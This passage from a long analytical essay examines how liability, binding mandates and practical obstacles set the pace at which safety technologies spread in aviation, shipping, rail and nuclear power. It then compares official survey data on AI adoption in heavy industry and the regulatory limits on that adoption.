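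So liability slows innovation under some arrangements but not others. The worst effects came when the cost fell on a supplier that earned little from the product and couldn't predict its exposure. If an early collision led to lawsuits over autonomous navigation, a seven-year slowdown would still matter to shipping, because it would come on top of the wait for approval.

Regulatory approval can reduce lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients could not bring most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the federal regulator's strictest review, and litigation over those devices fell. Certification gives ship and aircraft systems no such general protection. Extending it to them would reduce uncertainty for suppliers, but it would also make victims depend on reviewers who have very little experience with learned systems.

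### How liability can speed adoption

Two older studies that Galasso and Luo summarise found more innovation where liability was heavier. In the first, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. This is only a correlation, which may exist because research-intensive companies make riskier products. The second study provides stronger evidence. When some US states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, patenting of medical devices fell in those states compared with others, apparently because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less demand for equipment that prevents injuries.

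Shipping has its own precedent for liability when a company fails to adopt new technology. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, and the defendants argued that they had followed normal practice. A US appeals court held them liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade could have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". After the ruling, owners who did not supply radios risked being held liable for similar losses.

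A ruling like this strengthens the case for adoption by raising the liability of operators who do not adopt. In the worked example, suppose courts began to ask why a ship had no automatic collision warning, and the operator's share of liability without the system rose from 10% to 30%. Its expected liability without the system would then rise from $10,000 to $30,000. Adopting the system would add only $6,000 to that, even though the operator's share would be 60%. The total added cost would fall to $86,000, less than the $90,000 saving, so the operator would buy the system.

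Courts can press shipowners to adopt a device only if it is available and known to work, as radio receivers were by 1928. Advisory systems that warn an officer of a nearby vessel nearly meet that test because they are already common. But a court is unlikely to hold a shipowner liable for keeping a navigator on the bridge instead of switching to autonomous navigation.

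## How long earlier safety technologies took to spread

The owners of the T.J. Hooper broke no rule by sending their tug out without a radio. Since then, operators of ships, aircraft and trains have adopted most new safety equipment because a government or an international body required it. This equipment did not learn from data, but its path to adoption was like that of AI decision systems: once a product worked, regulators had to write a rule and operators had to install the product across long-lived fleets. The dates of these steps are public.

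### Ten technologies and their dates

In aviation, ground-proximity warning sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. An enhanced version adds a stored terrain map, so the alarm comes earlier. Collision avoidance equipment (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and directs pilots to climb or descend. ADS-B broadcasts an aircraft's position, as determined by satellite navigation. Ships have a similar broadcast, the automatic identification system (AIS), and electronic charts that show the ship's position on a screen. Ballast-water treatment kills organisms that ships would otherwise carry between seas in their tanks. Positive train control in the United States and the European Train Control System (ETCS) brake a train when its driver fails to. In nuclear plants, digital protection systems use computers instead of analogue circuits to determine when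 a reactor must shut down.

| Technology | Start | Binding rule adopted | Deadline | Near-complete use | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning, US airliners | About 1970 | 1974 | 1975 | About 1976 | 6 |
| TCAS, US airliners | 1981 | 1987 | 1991, moved to 1993 | 1993 | 12 |
| Enhanced ground-proximity warning, US airliners | 1996 | 2000 | 2005 | 2005 | 9 |
| ADS-B, US airliners | 2001 | 2010 | 2020 | 2020 | 19 |
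| Electronic charts, larger ships | 1995 | 2009 | 2012 to 2018 | 2018 | 23 |
| AIS, ships on international voyages | 1998 | 2000 | 2007, moved up to 2004 | 2004 | 6 |
| Ballast-water treatment | 2008 | 2004 | 2016, moved to 2024 | 2024 | 16 |
| Positive train control, US | 1990s | 2008 | 2015, moved to 2020 | 2020 | 20 to 30 |
| ETCS, main EU routes | 2002 | 2013 | 2030 | 17% at end of 2024 | 24 so far |
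| Digital reactor protection, US plants | 1990 (in Canada) | None | None | Not reached | 36 so far |

The start is the first use or trial in service, except for electronic charts and AIS, where it is the IMO's first performance standard, and ballast water, where it is the first type approval. "Near-complete" covers only the equipment that the rule applies to. The half-way point, which defines the adoption lag, comes somewhat earlier than near-complete adoption, but few regulators recorded it.

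The eight technologies that reached near-complete use took a median of 14 years to do so. The median wait for a rule was about five years, and the median time from the rule to near-complete use was about seven and a half.

Accidents did much to determine when safety equipment became mandatory. A TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing 92 people, and the FAA ordered ground-proximity warning the same month. Congress required TCAS the year after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82. In both cases the equipment already worked, and the rule came when the politics changed. AIS spread quickly because, after the attacks of September 2001, governments wanted to know which ships were approaching their coasts and brought the last deadline forward by more than two years.

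### Positive train control

The American case, positive train control, has the best records because Congress repeatedly asked why it was late. The system combines satellite positioning, trackside equipment and digital radio, and it applies the brakes if a crew ignores a red signal or takes a curve too fast.

Positive train control was first proposed decades before Congress acted. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) traces official pressure for it back to 1969, when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, first recommended such a system after a head-on collision in Connecticut. In the 1980s the railroad BNSF and Rockwell International developed a system that used satellite positioning, and other railroads worked on one that relied on trackside equipment. Both projects were abandoned. In 2005 the Federal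 Railroad Administration issued standards for railroads that wanted to install train control voluntarily. Apart from Amtrak's system in the north-east and about 60 route miles between Chicago and Detroit, the results were mostly pilot projects.

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver who was texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Thirty-four days later the president signed a law requiring positive train control, an automatic braking system, on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous cargoes. The deadline was the end of 2015. The House had earlier voted for a 2014 deadline, and the Senate for a 2018 deadline with a narrower scope. The House bill would have let the government grant extensions, but Congress dropped that power from the final law.

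By mid-2015 the regulator had received three of the 38 safety plans it needed to certify railroads' positive train control systems. Union Pacific had fully equipped none of its 6,532 locomotives, and BNSF had fully equipped 2,389 of 6,000. *Positive Train Control*, a September 2015 report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish one to five years late.

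Congress extended the deadline for positive train control two months before it fell due. According to *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* (Reyes, 2018), testimony by the Federal Railroad Administration's chief counsel, railroads then had until the end of 2018. They could have two more years if by then they had installed all the hardware, acquired the radio spectrum, trained the staff working on active lines and begun running the system in service. In mid-2019 the system was running on 87% of the required route miles, according to the agency's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). About 223 miles remained at the end of September 2020 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020), and on 29 December, two days before the final deadline, the agency announced that the system was in operation on all 57,536 miles.

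Congress gave railroads seven years to install positive train control, but the job took twelve. Rule-writing caused little of the delay, since the regulator issued the final technical requirements in January 2010 and never fundamentally changed them. A lawsuit by the railroads' trade association even led it to cut the required network from about 70,000 miles to 60,000. The delays came from practical problems. All the railroads needed the same four major suppliers of proven equipment at once, and some owners of radio spectrum refused to sell. The software was unreliable, and the equipment on each locomotive had to work on other companies' tracks as well as its owner's. Many commuter railroads also spent years negotiating with suppliers over insurance, liability and state law, and owners of autonomous ships may have faced similar delays.

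Without the mandate, the railroads would probably have adopted train control more slowly, because it cost far more than the official value of the deaths it could prevent. The investigators counted 145 accidents in 46 years that train control could have prevented, with more than 6,700 injuries and 300 deaths, or between six and seven deaths a year. The industry's association estimates that installation cost over $14 billion. Annual upkeep costs 15% to 20% of that, or $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion. Upkeep alone comes to more than $300 million for each death prevented, at a time when US transport officials valued a prevented death at about $10 million.

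This calculation leaves out injuries, damage and any gains in efficiency, and past accidents may understate the risk of a chlorine tanker rupturing in a city. Even so, no plausible adjustment makes the system profitable for a freight railroad. If adoption had depended on profit, as it did for Griliches's corn farmers, most of these railroads would not have switched at all. Nearly all of the adoption happened because of the mandate, and the federal government helped with about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

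US railroads also installed positive train control only where the law required it. The finished system covers about 41% of the network's roughly 140,000 route miles, which is below the usual adoption threshold of half an industry.

### Electronic charts

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) phased in its requirement for electronic chart systems (ECDIS), applying it to new ships first and existing ships later, rather than setting one deadline for all. An ECDIS shows the ship's position continuously on an official digital chart and can warn the officer of shallow water ahead.

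The IMO at first only permitted it. From 2002 a ship could carry the system in place of paper charts. In 2009 the organisation made it compulsory, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2011, according to IMO's *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)*. The British notice *MIN 390*, from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, reproduces the legal text, and the schedule runs as follows for ships on international voyages:

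| Ship type and gross tonnage | New ships, built from | Existing ships, first survey from |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships, 500 and over | July 2012 | July 2014 |
| Tankers, 3,000 and over | July 2012 | July 2015 |
| Other cargo ships, 50,000 and over | July 2013 | July 2016 |
| Other cargo ships, 20,000 to 50,000 | July 2013 | July 2017 |
| Other cargo ships, 10,000 to 20,000 | July 2013 | July 2018 |
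| Other cargo ships, 3,000 to 10,000 | July 2014 | No requirement |

The order roughly follows how bad an accident would be, and it also spreads out the work. Retrofitting equipment already in service with a new system takes technicians and training time, and the schedule gave suppliers six years of steady orders. Existing ships had until their first survey after the date, so even ships in the same row did not all need a technician in the same month. American railroads, by contrast, all went to the same few suppliers with the same deadline.

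Flag states could exempt ships that would leave service within two years from installing an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), according to *ECDIS Mandate* by PRIMAR, a distributor of electronic charts. The date of keel-laying decided whether a ship counted as new, which affected its deadline. A 15,000-ton cargo ship whose keel was laid in June 2013 had until 2018 to install the system, while one whose keel was laid a month later needed it on delivery.

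A 5,000-ton container ship like the one trading between the Netherlands and Britain never needs electronic charts under this rule if its keel was laid before July 2014. The requirement therefore reaches small cargo ships of this class only as new ships replace old ones. If the ships last 25 years, their ages are spread evenly and no owner fits the system voluntarily, half the class will have it around the start of 2027 and all of it in 2039. Tankers reached full coverage about two decades earlier under the same amendment.

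In September 2013 the tanker Ovit ran aground in the Dover Strait while navigating by electronic chart. British investigators found that the officer had not planned or checked the route properly and that the system's audible alarm did not work. A mandate can put a device on every ship by a given date, but crews may take longer to learn to use it competently.

### European train control

Europe had automatic train protection before it began work on a common system. The American regulator noted that Germany, Britain and France had forms of it from the 1930s. But each country had its own system, so a locomotive crossing several borders needed several sets of equipment. ETCS was meant to replace these with a single standard. Together with a common radio system, it makes up the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS).

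The rollout of the European Train Control System (ETCS) has gone badly. At the end of 2024, it was installed on about 12,400 km, or 10%, of the EU's trans-European transport network and on 8,730 vehicles, or 19% of the fleet, according to the European Union Agency for Railways (*Third ERTMS work plan*). EU law requires it by 2030 on the core network, which consists of the most important routes. Railway Pro's *Trackside ERTMS deployment* reports that ETCS covers 10,600 km of the core network, or 17%, and that national plans add up to 32,600 km, or 51%, by 2030. Governments are therefore planning to equip only about half of the core network by their own deadline.

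Even that plan is optimistic. Since a Swiss pilot line opened in 2002, the core network has gained an average of about 480 km a year. The national plans imply nearly 3,700 km a year from 2025 to 2030, more than seven times as fast. If countries reached that pace and kept it up, they would finish the core around 2039.

Most of the obstacles to ETCS come from having to convert the track and the trains separately. The large freight railroads in the United States own both, but in Europe one body usually runs the track and other companies run the trains. A train operator gains little from installing ETCS while most lines still use the national system, and a track manager can't remove the national system while most trains depend on it. Both therefore pay for two systems during the changeover, and each would rather the other went first. Railway News' *EU Confirms 50% ERTMS Target Miss on TEN-T Network*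 counts more than 20 national systems still to be retired.

In 2017 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, recommended legally binding dates for switching off the national signalling systems, according to the International Railway Journal's *EU audit exposes reluctance to invest in ERTMS*. This was sensible advice, because a deadline for installing the new equipment does not break the deadlock the way a deadline for switching off the old equipment does.

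The common standard also became less uniform as countries applied it. Railways adopted successive versions and added functions to match their own operating rules, so a locomotive with ETCS for one country could need new software and another approval for the next. The Austrian Court of Audit's *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) reported in July that systems already converted were still awaiting approval.

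Fragmentation explains much, but not all, of the difference between twelve years in America and more than two decades in Europe. American railroads were adding protection to many lines that had none, whereas European railroads are largely replacing protection that works. In Europe, therefore, each year of delay leads to fewer deaths, and finance ministries can more easily postpone the spending.

### Where no rule compelled adoption

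Spare parts for analogue equipment were getting harder to find, which gave nuclear plants a reason to want digital protection systems. Canada's Darlington plant started up in 1990 with computers running its shutdown systems, after a long argument with the regulator over how to verify the software. France, Japan and Britain put digital protection into new reactors later that decade. The United States did not have a plant with a fully digital protection system until 2011, when Oconee in South Carolina became the first after a review of about two years. Most American reactors kept their analogue systems.

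The regulator's main worry was that one software error could disable all of a reactor's protection channels at once. Applicants had to analyse that case and often add a different kind of backup. Utilities could avoid this process by repairing their existing equipment, and no rule limited how long they could do so.

In 1991 the IMO allowed governments to run trials in which a ship's officer was the sole lookout in darkness. Supporters argued that radar, automatic plotting and bridge alarms let one person do what had taken two. AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials* reports that about 30 ships took part, and that early results indicated "at least the same degree of safety" as the usual arrangement. But in June 1996 the IMO asked governments to stop the trials indefinitely.

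MarineLink reports that governments dropped the trials of the one-man bridge under pressure from several countries, then revived them until the end of 1997 so that the IMO could evaluate the results. The convention on watchkeeping did not change. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned in a notice that owners and masters who left one officer alone at night ran a serious risk of prosecution.

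AJOT's account comes from a press release by Groke Technologies, which sells lookout systems, so its verdict on the trials should be read with some care. The trials were also small. Thirty ships over five years make at most 150 ship-years, so under the 3/n rule, even a record with no accidents would have left an accident rate of 2% per ship per year plausible. Sceptical governments could reasonably have wanted more evidence, but stopping the trials meant that no more was collected, and the question then received almost no attention for a quarter of a century.

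In 2023 the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping asked the IMO to lift the ban, arguing that new sensors may outperform human eyes and that the ban could hinder trials of autonomous ships. The IMO sent the question to a specialist sub-committee that met in February 2025. DNV's summary of that meeting, *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* (2025), records no decision to lift the ban. It reports that the committee now aims to finish its general review of the watchkeeping convention in 2031, which would be 40 years after the first trials.

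### What a binding date changes

Safety technologies were usually not widely adopted until a binding rule required them, after which adoption was usually close to total. After nearly four decades of official recommendations had produced little, positive train control went from scattered pilots to every mile where it was required in twelve years. Ships had been allowed to use electronic charts instead of paper for seven years before the IMO decided to require them.

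The before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of rules, however, because regulators tend to order equipment that is already close to spreading. Enhanced ground-proximity warning is the clearest example. Large American airlines had committed to fitting it before the FAA's 2000 rule, since it cost little compared with an aircraft and protected their own passengers, so the rule mainly affected the remaining airlines. Rules had the largest effect where the adopter bore the costs and others benefited, or where a device was useful only if nearly everyone had it. ADS-B is an example of the latter, because an aircraft's broadcast position helps controllers only if nearly all the aircraft around it are broadcasting too.

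An expected rule that has not been finalised can slow the spread of a technology. The ballast-water convention of 2004 came before any approved product, and it could not take effect until 30 countries with 35% of the world's tonnage had ratified it. That took twelve years, and the convention entered into force a year later, in September 2017. The United States, which had not joined, set up its own approval process, and its Coast Guard approved a first system only in December 2016. Waiting was prudent for shipowners, because those who bought early could have ended up with a machine that American authorities would not accept.

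Deadlines are also extended when the equipment isn't ready. The deadline for TCAS was extended by two years, for train control by five and for ballast water by eight.

For AI decision systems, the more important difference is whether rules require a technology or only permit it. Nearly every fast case in the table depended on an order to install. The rules now being prepared for learned systems mostly just permit their use. This includes the MASS Code, which cannot become binding before 2032 and even then would not require owners to buy autonomous ships. The nearest precedents are the American train control standards of 2005 and the electronic chart rule before 2009. In both cases, most of the industry had not adopted the technology by the time a mandate replaced permission.

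### Adoption lags across countries

Economists have measured adoption on a much larger scale and found longer delays. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The estimate in an earlier version (2008) was 47 years.

Their method starts from the observation that a technology's curve looks much the same in every country once it is shifted sideways and downward. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends the method to 25 technologies and explains the two shifts. A sideways shift means the technology arrived later. A downward shift means the country uses it less intensively even after it has arrived, perhaps because of taxes, poor infrastructure or barriers to entry.

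The difficulty is to find the arrival date when nobody wrote it down. In simplified form, the model is

ln(use) = a + ln(income) + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

where t is the current year and T the year of arrival. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b captures steady growth. The last term adds c/(t − T) to the growth rate each year, which is 0.2c five years after arrival but only 0.02c after fifty. A curve that still bends sharply therefore belongs to a recent arrival, and one that has straightened out belongs to an old one. The model can estimate T from the shape of the curve alone, without any record of the first steamship or telephone.

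This 45-year figure is compatible with the table's median of 14 years because the two measure different things. Comin and Hobijn count the years until a technology first arrives in a country, and their average includes many poor countries that waited a long time. The table tracks the spread of equipment that already works, either within one rich country or across a world fleet under common rules. International rules remove much of the delay between countries. The IMO's chart schedule, for example, applied to Greek, Liberian and Chinese ships from the same dates.

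Newer technologies spread faster in the cross-country data. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, covers 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, in 139 countries. It finds that lags averaged 41 years and declined over time. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the gap between countries closed by about 4% a year for a typical technology, a rate that would halve the gap in about 17 years. The gap closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

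Some of this decline may be an artifact of the shorter record for newer technologies. Nobody can yet observe a 60-year lag for something invented in 1990, so recent technologies will tend to look faster to spread unless the estimate accounts for countries that have not yet adopted them. The convergence result is less affected by this problem, and mobile phones did spread faster than landlines.

The safety systems show no such acceleration. Ground-proximity warning took about six years from 1970, ADS-B took 19 from 2001, and ETCS has taken more than 24 so far. Ten cases can't establish a trend, but the later systems probably took longer because they need ground stations, shared radio channels and other operators' cooperation, while the early devices worked alone in one cockpit. A learned system that stays inside one vehicle might spread more like the early devices, and a network of remote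 control rooms more like ETCS.

Comin and colleagues also found that the spread of technologies no longer fits the logistic curve once the data include how intensively each adopter uses them. The working paper finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. The Ovit's officer likewise had an electronic chart but hardly used it as a safety system.

### Missing cases and movable start dates

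Successes are the easiest entries to find for a list like this, because a mandate produces a law, a deadline and a completion announcement, while a system that railroads abandon may leave only one paragraph in a report about its successor. The table's median of 14 years covers only technologies that finished spreading. The two unfinished ones have already taken longer than that, so they can be included without a final date, which raises the median to 17.5 years. Adding the single night watch, at 35 years since its first trials, raises it to 19. There must be other abandoned systems that would raise it further, or that would show there is no typical lag because many technologies never spread.

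The choice of start date matters even more. For positive train control the official history offers at least five:

| Starting point | Year | Years until completion in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order to install early automatic train control | 1922 | 98 |
| Accident investigators' first recommendation | 1969 | 51 |
| Railroad associations define the core functions | 1984 | 36 |
| Federal standards for voluntary installation | 2005 | 15 |
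| Congress passes the mandate | 2008 | 12 |

The main table counts from Amtrak's deployment in the 1990s, which is reasonable because the equipment was working on real trains. But Amtrak's design suited a passenger corridor, and freight railroads later chose a different one that was still running on pilot lines in 2008. Counting from 2008, on the view that the freight version was not technically usable until then, gives a lag of twelve years and is also defensible. Anyone who uses these lags to estimate how long AI will take to spread has to decide when AI counts as technically usable.

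## Where AI is already used, and how much of the delay is regulation

Official surveys show roughly how many companies in transport, mining, utilities and manufacturing already use AI, but they define use so broadly that a shipping line whose clerk drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that operates self-steering ships.

### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes results every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and 10% said yes that September. The Bureau then changed the question to "any of its business functions", which accounts for most of the rise to 17.3% reported by Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation.

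Use has kept growing under the broader question. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, shows 24.6% of businesses using AI by early October 2026 and 25.0% by the start of November. Between those dates, the Census Bureau reworded the question again to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new text, which gives computer vision for quality control as an example, so a few more factories may now answer yes.

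AI use varies widely between sectors. The spring figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the winter figures come from Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026).

| US sector | Businesses using AI in any function | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | Spring 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Spring 2026 |
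| All sectors | 19.8% | Spring 2026 |
| Retail | About 14% | Spring 2026 |
| Manufacturing | About 12% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Transportation | Under 10% | Winter 2025–26 |

A transport business is therefore about half as likely as the average business to use AI. But the Bureau counts a railway with 30,000 employees and a haulier with three lorries as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. By October 2026, about 40% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The low figure for transportation mostly reflects small hauliers and reveals little about airlines or railways.

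Companies that use AI seldom use it to run equipment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same research, reports that 52% of adopters use it for sales and marketing and 41% for IT. They use it least in functions that include production, distribution and sourcing, which is where a mine or a railway would put an AI decision system.

Estimates of AI use in manufacturing depend heavily on how it is measured. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8% used some AI as of 2021. That is nearly twice the 12% of manufacturing businesses that reported using it more than four years later. The gap probably reflects differences between the surveys rather than factories abandoning AI. The first survey counted plants with any AI use, while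 the second counted firms, most of them tiny, and asked only about the past two weeks. When the paper weighted plants by how intensively they used AI, adoption was far lower.

Europe's figures are similar overall. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, and the most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, asks about a list of technologies instead of business functions. The list includes machines that move autonomously, which are among the least used. In the 2024 survey, about 49% of information and communication companies used AI, compared with about 16% or less in manufacturing, energy and transport. The survey excludes mining because it covers only sectors from manufacturing onwards in the EU's industry classification,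 according to EU Reporter.

Other ways of counting give much higher numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three American surveys that estimated AI use at 18%, 41% and 78%, depending on who was surveyed and what counted as use. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) uses payments data to show that more than half of the businesses covered were paying for an AI product by September 2026. These figures could all be true even if heavy industry used almost no AI decision systems. The Census Bureau's question about using AI to produce goods or services came closest to measuring such systems, but the Bureau has stopped asking it.

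### Advisory systems spread without waiting

A ship does not need approval for a new status when its owner adds software that only advises the crew. Crossley, writing for the insurer West in May 2026, told shipowners to answer "Not applicable" when a form asks for the degree of autonomy of an ordinary crewed ship, even one with an integrated bridge, engine-room automation and decision support. The MASS framework covers ships whose automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control. A program that warns of a nearby vessel or proposes a faster route does none of these, so the ship stays outside the framework, though the equipment may still need type approval.

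Two aviation systems make a closer comparison. In 2020 Alaska Airlines tested Flyways, a program that uses machine learning to suggest better routes to dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and share responsibility for them with the captain. The airline said the six-month trial saved 480,000 gallons of fuel, and it adopted the program in 2021. The Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruise altitudes does a similar low-risk job, but it sits in the cockpit, so Collins first had to agree on an issue paper with the FAA.

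Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast when a part will fail. Airbus launched its data platform Skywise in 2017, and airlines have since connected more than 10,000 aircraft to it. An airline that gets a warning can replace a pump early without asking its aviation authority, but it needs the authority's agreement to use the same predictions to skip an inspection in its approved maintenance programme.

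In most of these industries, an operator can usually add software to existing checks immediately, but has to ask the regulator before removing the person or inspection that the software might replace. The savings come mostly from removal, which explains how AI can be common on ships and aircraft while wages and crew numbers hardly change. Because added software usually needs no approval, regulators often don't review its advice, so a crew may be the first to find out that a routing program performs badly in an unusual storm.

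### Trucks, trains and metros

People who argue that regulation slows AI adoption in other heavy industries usually point to private mine sites, where machines do roughly what trains and ships do but need far fewer permissions.

| Operation | First unattended service | Scale | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks on mine sites | 2008, Chile | 3,832 trucks in July 2025 | Mine owner and local mining regulator |
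| Rio Tinto's ore trains | 2018 | About 200 locomotives, 1,700 km of track | Rio Tinto and the national rail regulator |
| Metros | 1981, Kobe | 1,026 km in 42 cities by 2018 | City operator and rail or transit regulator |
| Main-line passenger trains | None in regular service | Automatic driving with a driver in the cab | Track manager, train operators, national and EU bodies |
| Cargo ships | None in regular service | A few ships with crews aboard | Flag, coastal and port states, classification society |

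The Chilean trucks belonged to the copper company Codelco, and Rio Tinto began its own trials in the same year. A mine has other advantages besides a short list of approvals. The company fences off the site, maps it and trains everyone on it, and a truck that can't interpret its surroundings can stop. Labour is also expensive at a remote mine, because a truck that runs around the clock needs several drivers, whom the company has to fly in, house and feed.

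Rio Tinto announced AutoHaul, its driverless train project, in February 2012 and planned to finish it in 2015. A train first ran with nobody aboard in October 2017, over nearly 100 km. Australia's rail safety regulator approved the system in May 2018, and the first driverless ore delivery followed in July. The rollout was complete by the end of 2018, three years late, largely because of software problems. Approval came about seven months after the first driverless run, in a project that took nearly seven years. The regulator's requirements may also have affected the earlier engineering, so its total effect on the schedule could have been more than seven months.

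Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track, the trains and the port, so it did not need a rival's cooperation to run driverless trains. It also bears most of the losses when something goes wrong. In May 2024 one of its driverless trains hit stationary wagons and derailed, but nobody was hurt. A similar collision on a shared line could have involved several companies and their insurers.

BHP, another mining company, runs comparable ore trains through the same region under the same regulator, but it still had drivers aboard them in early 2025, more than six years after Rio Tinto had shown that such trains could run without drivers. Regulatory approval can't explain that difference. BHP presumably weighed the cost, its own signalling and the time a driver adds to each trip, and decided to wait. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it is the closest thing to a controlled comparison that these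 industries offer.

In metros, too, much of the delay seems to come from causes other than regulation. Regulators have allowed driverless passenger trains since Kobe's Port Liner opened in 1981, and Lille followed in 1983. Yet in 2018 the public transport association UITP counted only 1,026 km of driverless metro, about 7% of the world's metro track. Cities had built most of it to be driverless from the start. Converting an old line requires new signalling, new or modified trains and usually platform doors, all while passengers keep using it. Paris finished converting Line 1, which opened in 1900, in 2012. It didn't finish Line 4 until early 2024, even though the authorities had already approved the same kind of conversion.

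Thameslink trains in London have driven themselves through the city centre since 2018, with a driver in the cab to watch the line and close the doors. Most driverless metros, and AutoHaul, use conventional programmed automation. Metro trains don't need to detect obstacles because tunnels and platform doors keep them away. Main lines have level crossings, trespassers, animals and slow freight trains, which a driverless system must detect. That requires machine learning, so main-line rail faces a harder technical problem as well as more authorities.

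The first vessels to operate without a crew aboard are small. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that surveys the seabed and is controlled from shore. It does work that used to need a much larger ship, with 75% fewer crew. Marit is regulated by the same Norwegian authorities and uses some of the same technology, but still has a crew of two. Approval is part of the difference, but Marit also carries freight across a busy fjord and is meant to navigate largely by itself.

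### A seven-year argument over track inspection

American railroads are the clearest case of regulation holding back a working technology. Federal rules require a person to inspect most busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Railroads can also fit cars in ordinary trains with lasers, cameras and other automated sensors, which measure the track's gauge and alignment under a full load, at normal speed and far more often than an inspector could.

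Railroads have never needed permission to run automated track-inspection cars, but they do need it to reduce visual inspections. In 2018 BNSF, one of the largest railroads, began a test programme with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) that gradually reduced visual inspections as automated ones increased. The industry reported that the rate of unnoticed track-geometry defects fell by more than 90%. In January 2021 the FRA gave BNSF a waiver to continue on part of its network.

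BNSF then asked to add more lines, and in 2022 the agency refused. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency had not adequately justified the refusal. In 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked for an industry-wide waiver to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The agency granted a waiver that December but required visual inspections once a week.

The union for track workers objected that automated systems can detect only about six of the 23 kinds of defect that inspectors have to look for. A laser that measures the distance between rails can't detect a blocked drain or plants growing over the track. Both sides have a financial interest, since the union's members stand to lose work and the railroads stand to save wages, though their claims are compatible. The automated cars are much better than inspectors at finding geometry defects, but they can't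 measure some of the defects that inspectors find. The 90% figure covers only geometry defects. It also comes from lines where railroads added a great deal of automated testing, so it doesn't show the effect of fewer visual checks alone.

Weekly inspections are a sensible compromise on that evidence. Nearly five years passed between BNSF's first waiver and the national one, and the technology hardly changed. The regulatory process caused most of that delay. The railroads used the machines throughout, but the savings came later.

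### What nuclear plants let AI do

Nuclear operators mostly use AI to find and summarise information. Ontario Power Generation worked with Microsoft to develop ChatOPG, an assistant for its staff. In late 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric began installing a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon plant in California to search the plant's technical documents. Neither tool can operate plant equipment. Verma and Williams add that engineers, researchers and students also use general chatbots for data analysis and report writing, and that this use is poorly documented.

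Under a US rule known as 50.59, a nuclear plant may change its equipment or procedures without prior approval if its own evaluation shows, among other tests, that the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the chance or consequences of an accident. An AI tool for searching documents passes easily, but software that decides when to shut down a reactor would almost certainly need a licence amendment, a process that helped delay digital protection systems.

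The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has prepared for applications to use AI but has not invited many. Its 2023 AI strategic plan describes four levels of AI use, from software that gives a person insight, through collaboration and supervised operation, to full autonomy. The commission expects regulatory scrutiny to increase with each level. In 2024 the American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles under which the evidence required also depends on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy. Neither document specifies how well a neural network has to perform. Verma and Williams doubt that traditional safety cases, the structured arguments that plants submit to regulators, can supply the certainty nuclear applications need. The published safety cases for AI that they found are for hypothetical systems.

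Researchers are nevertheless working on reactors that would run with few operators or none. The financial case is strongest for small reactors at remote sites, where a full control-room staff would cost a large share of the revenue. An existing plant with a thousand employees would save relatively little by removing a few operators, so its owner has less reason to press the regulator for a change.

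### Causes other than regulation

Factories can install most AI without a safety regulator's permission, but they still adopt it slowly. The reasons McElheran and colleagues heard most often were cost and the lack of an applicable use, followed by a shortage of expertise. Plants that used AI tended to have cloud computing and predictive analytics already. AI use was not associated with older on-premises IT or with high productivity. A well-run, fully computerised plant can therefore still be unable to feed its data to a learned system.

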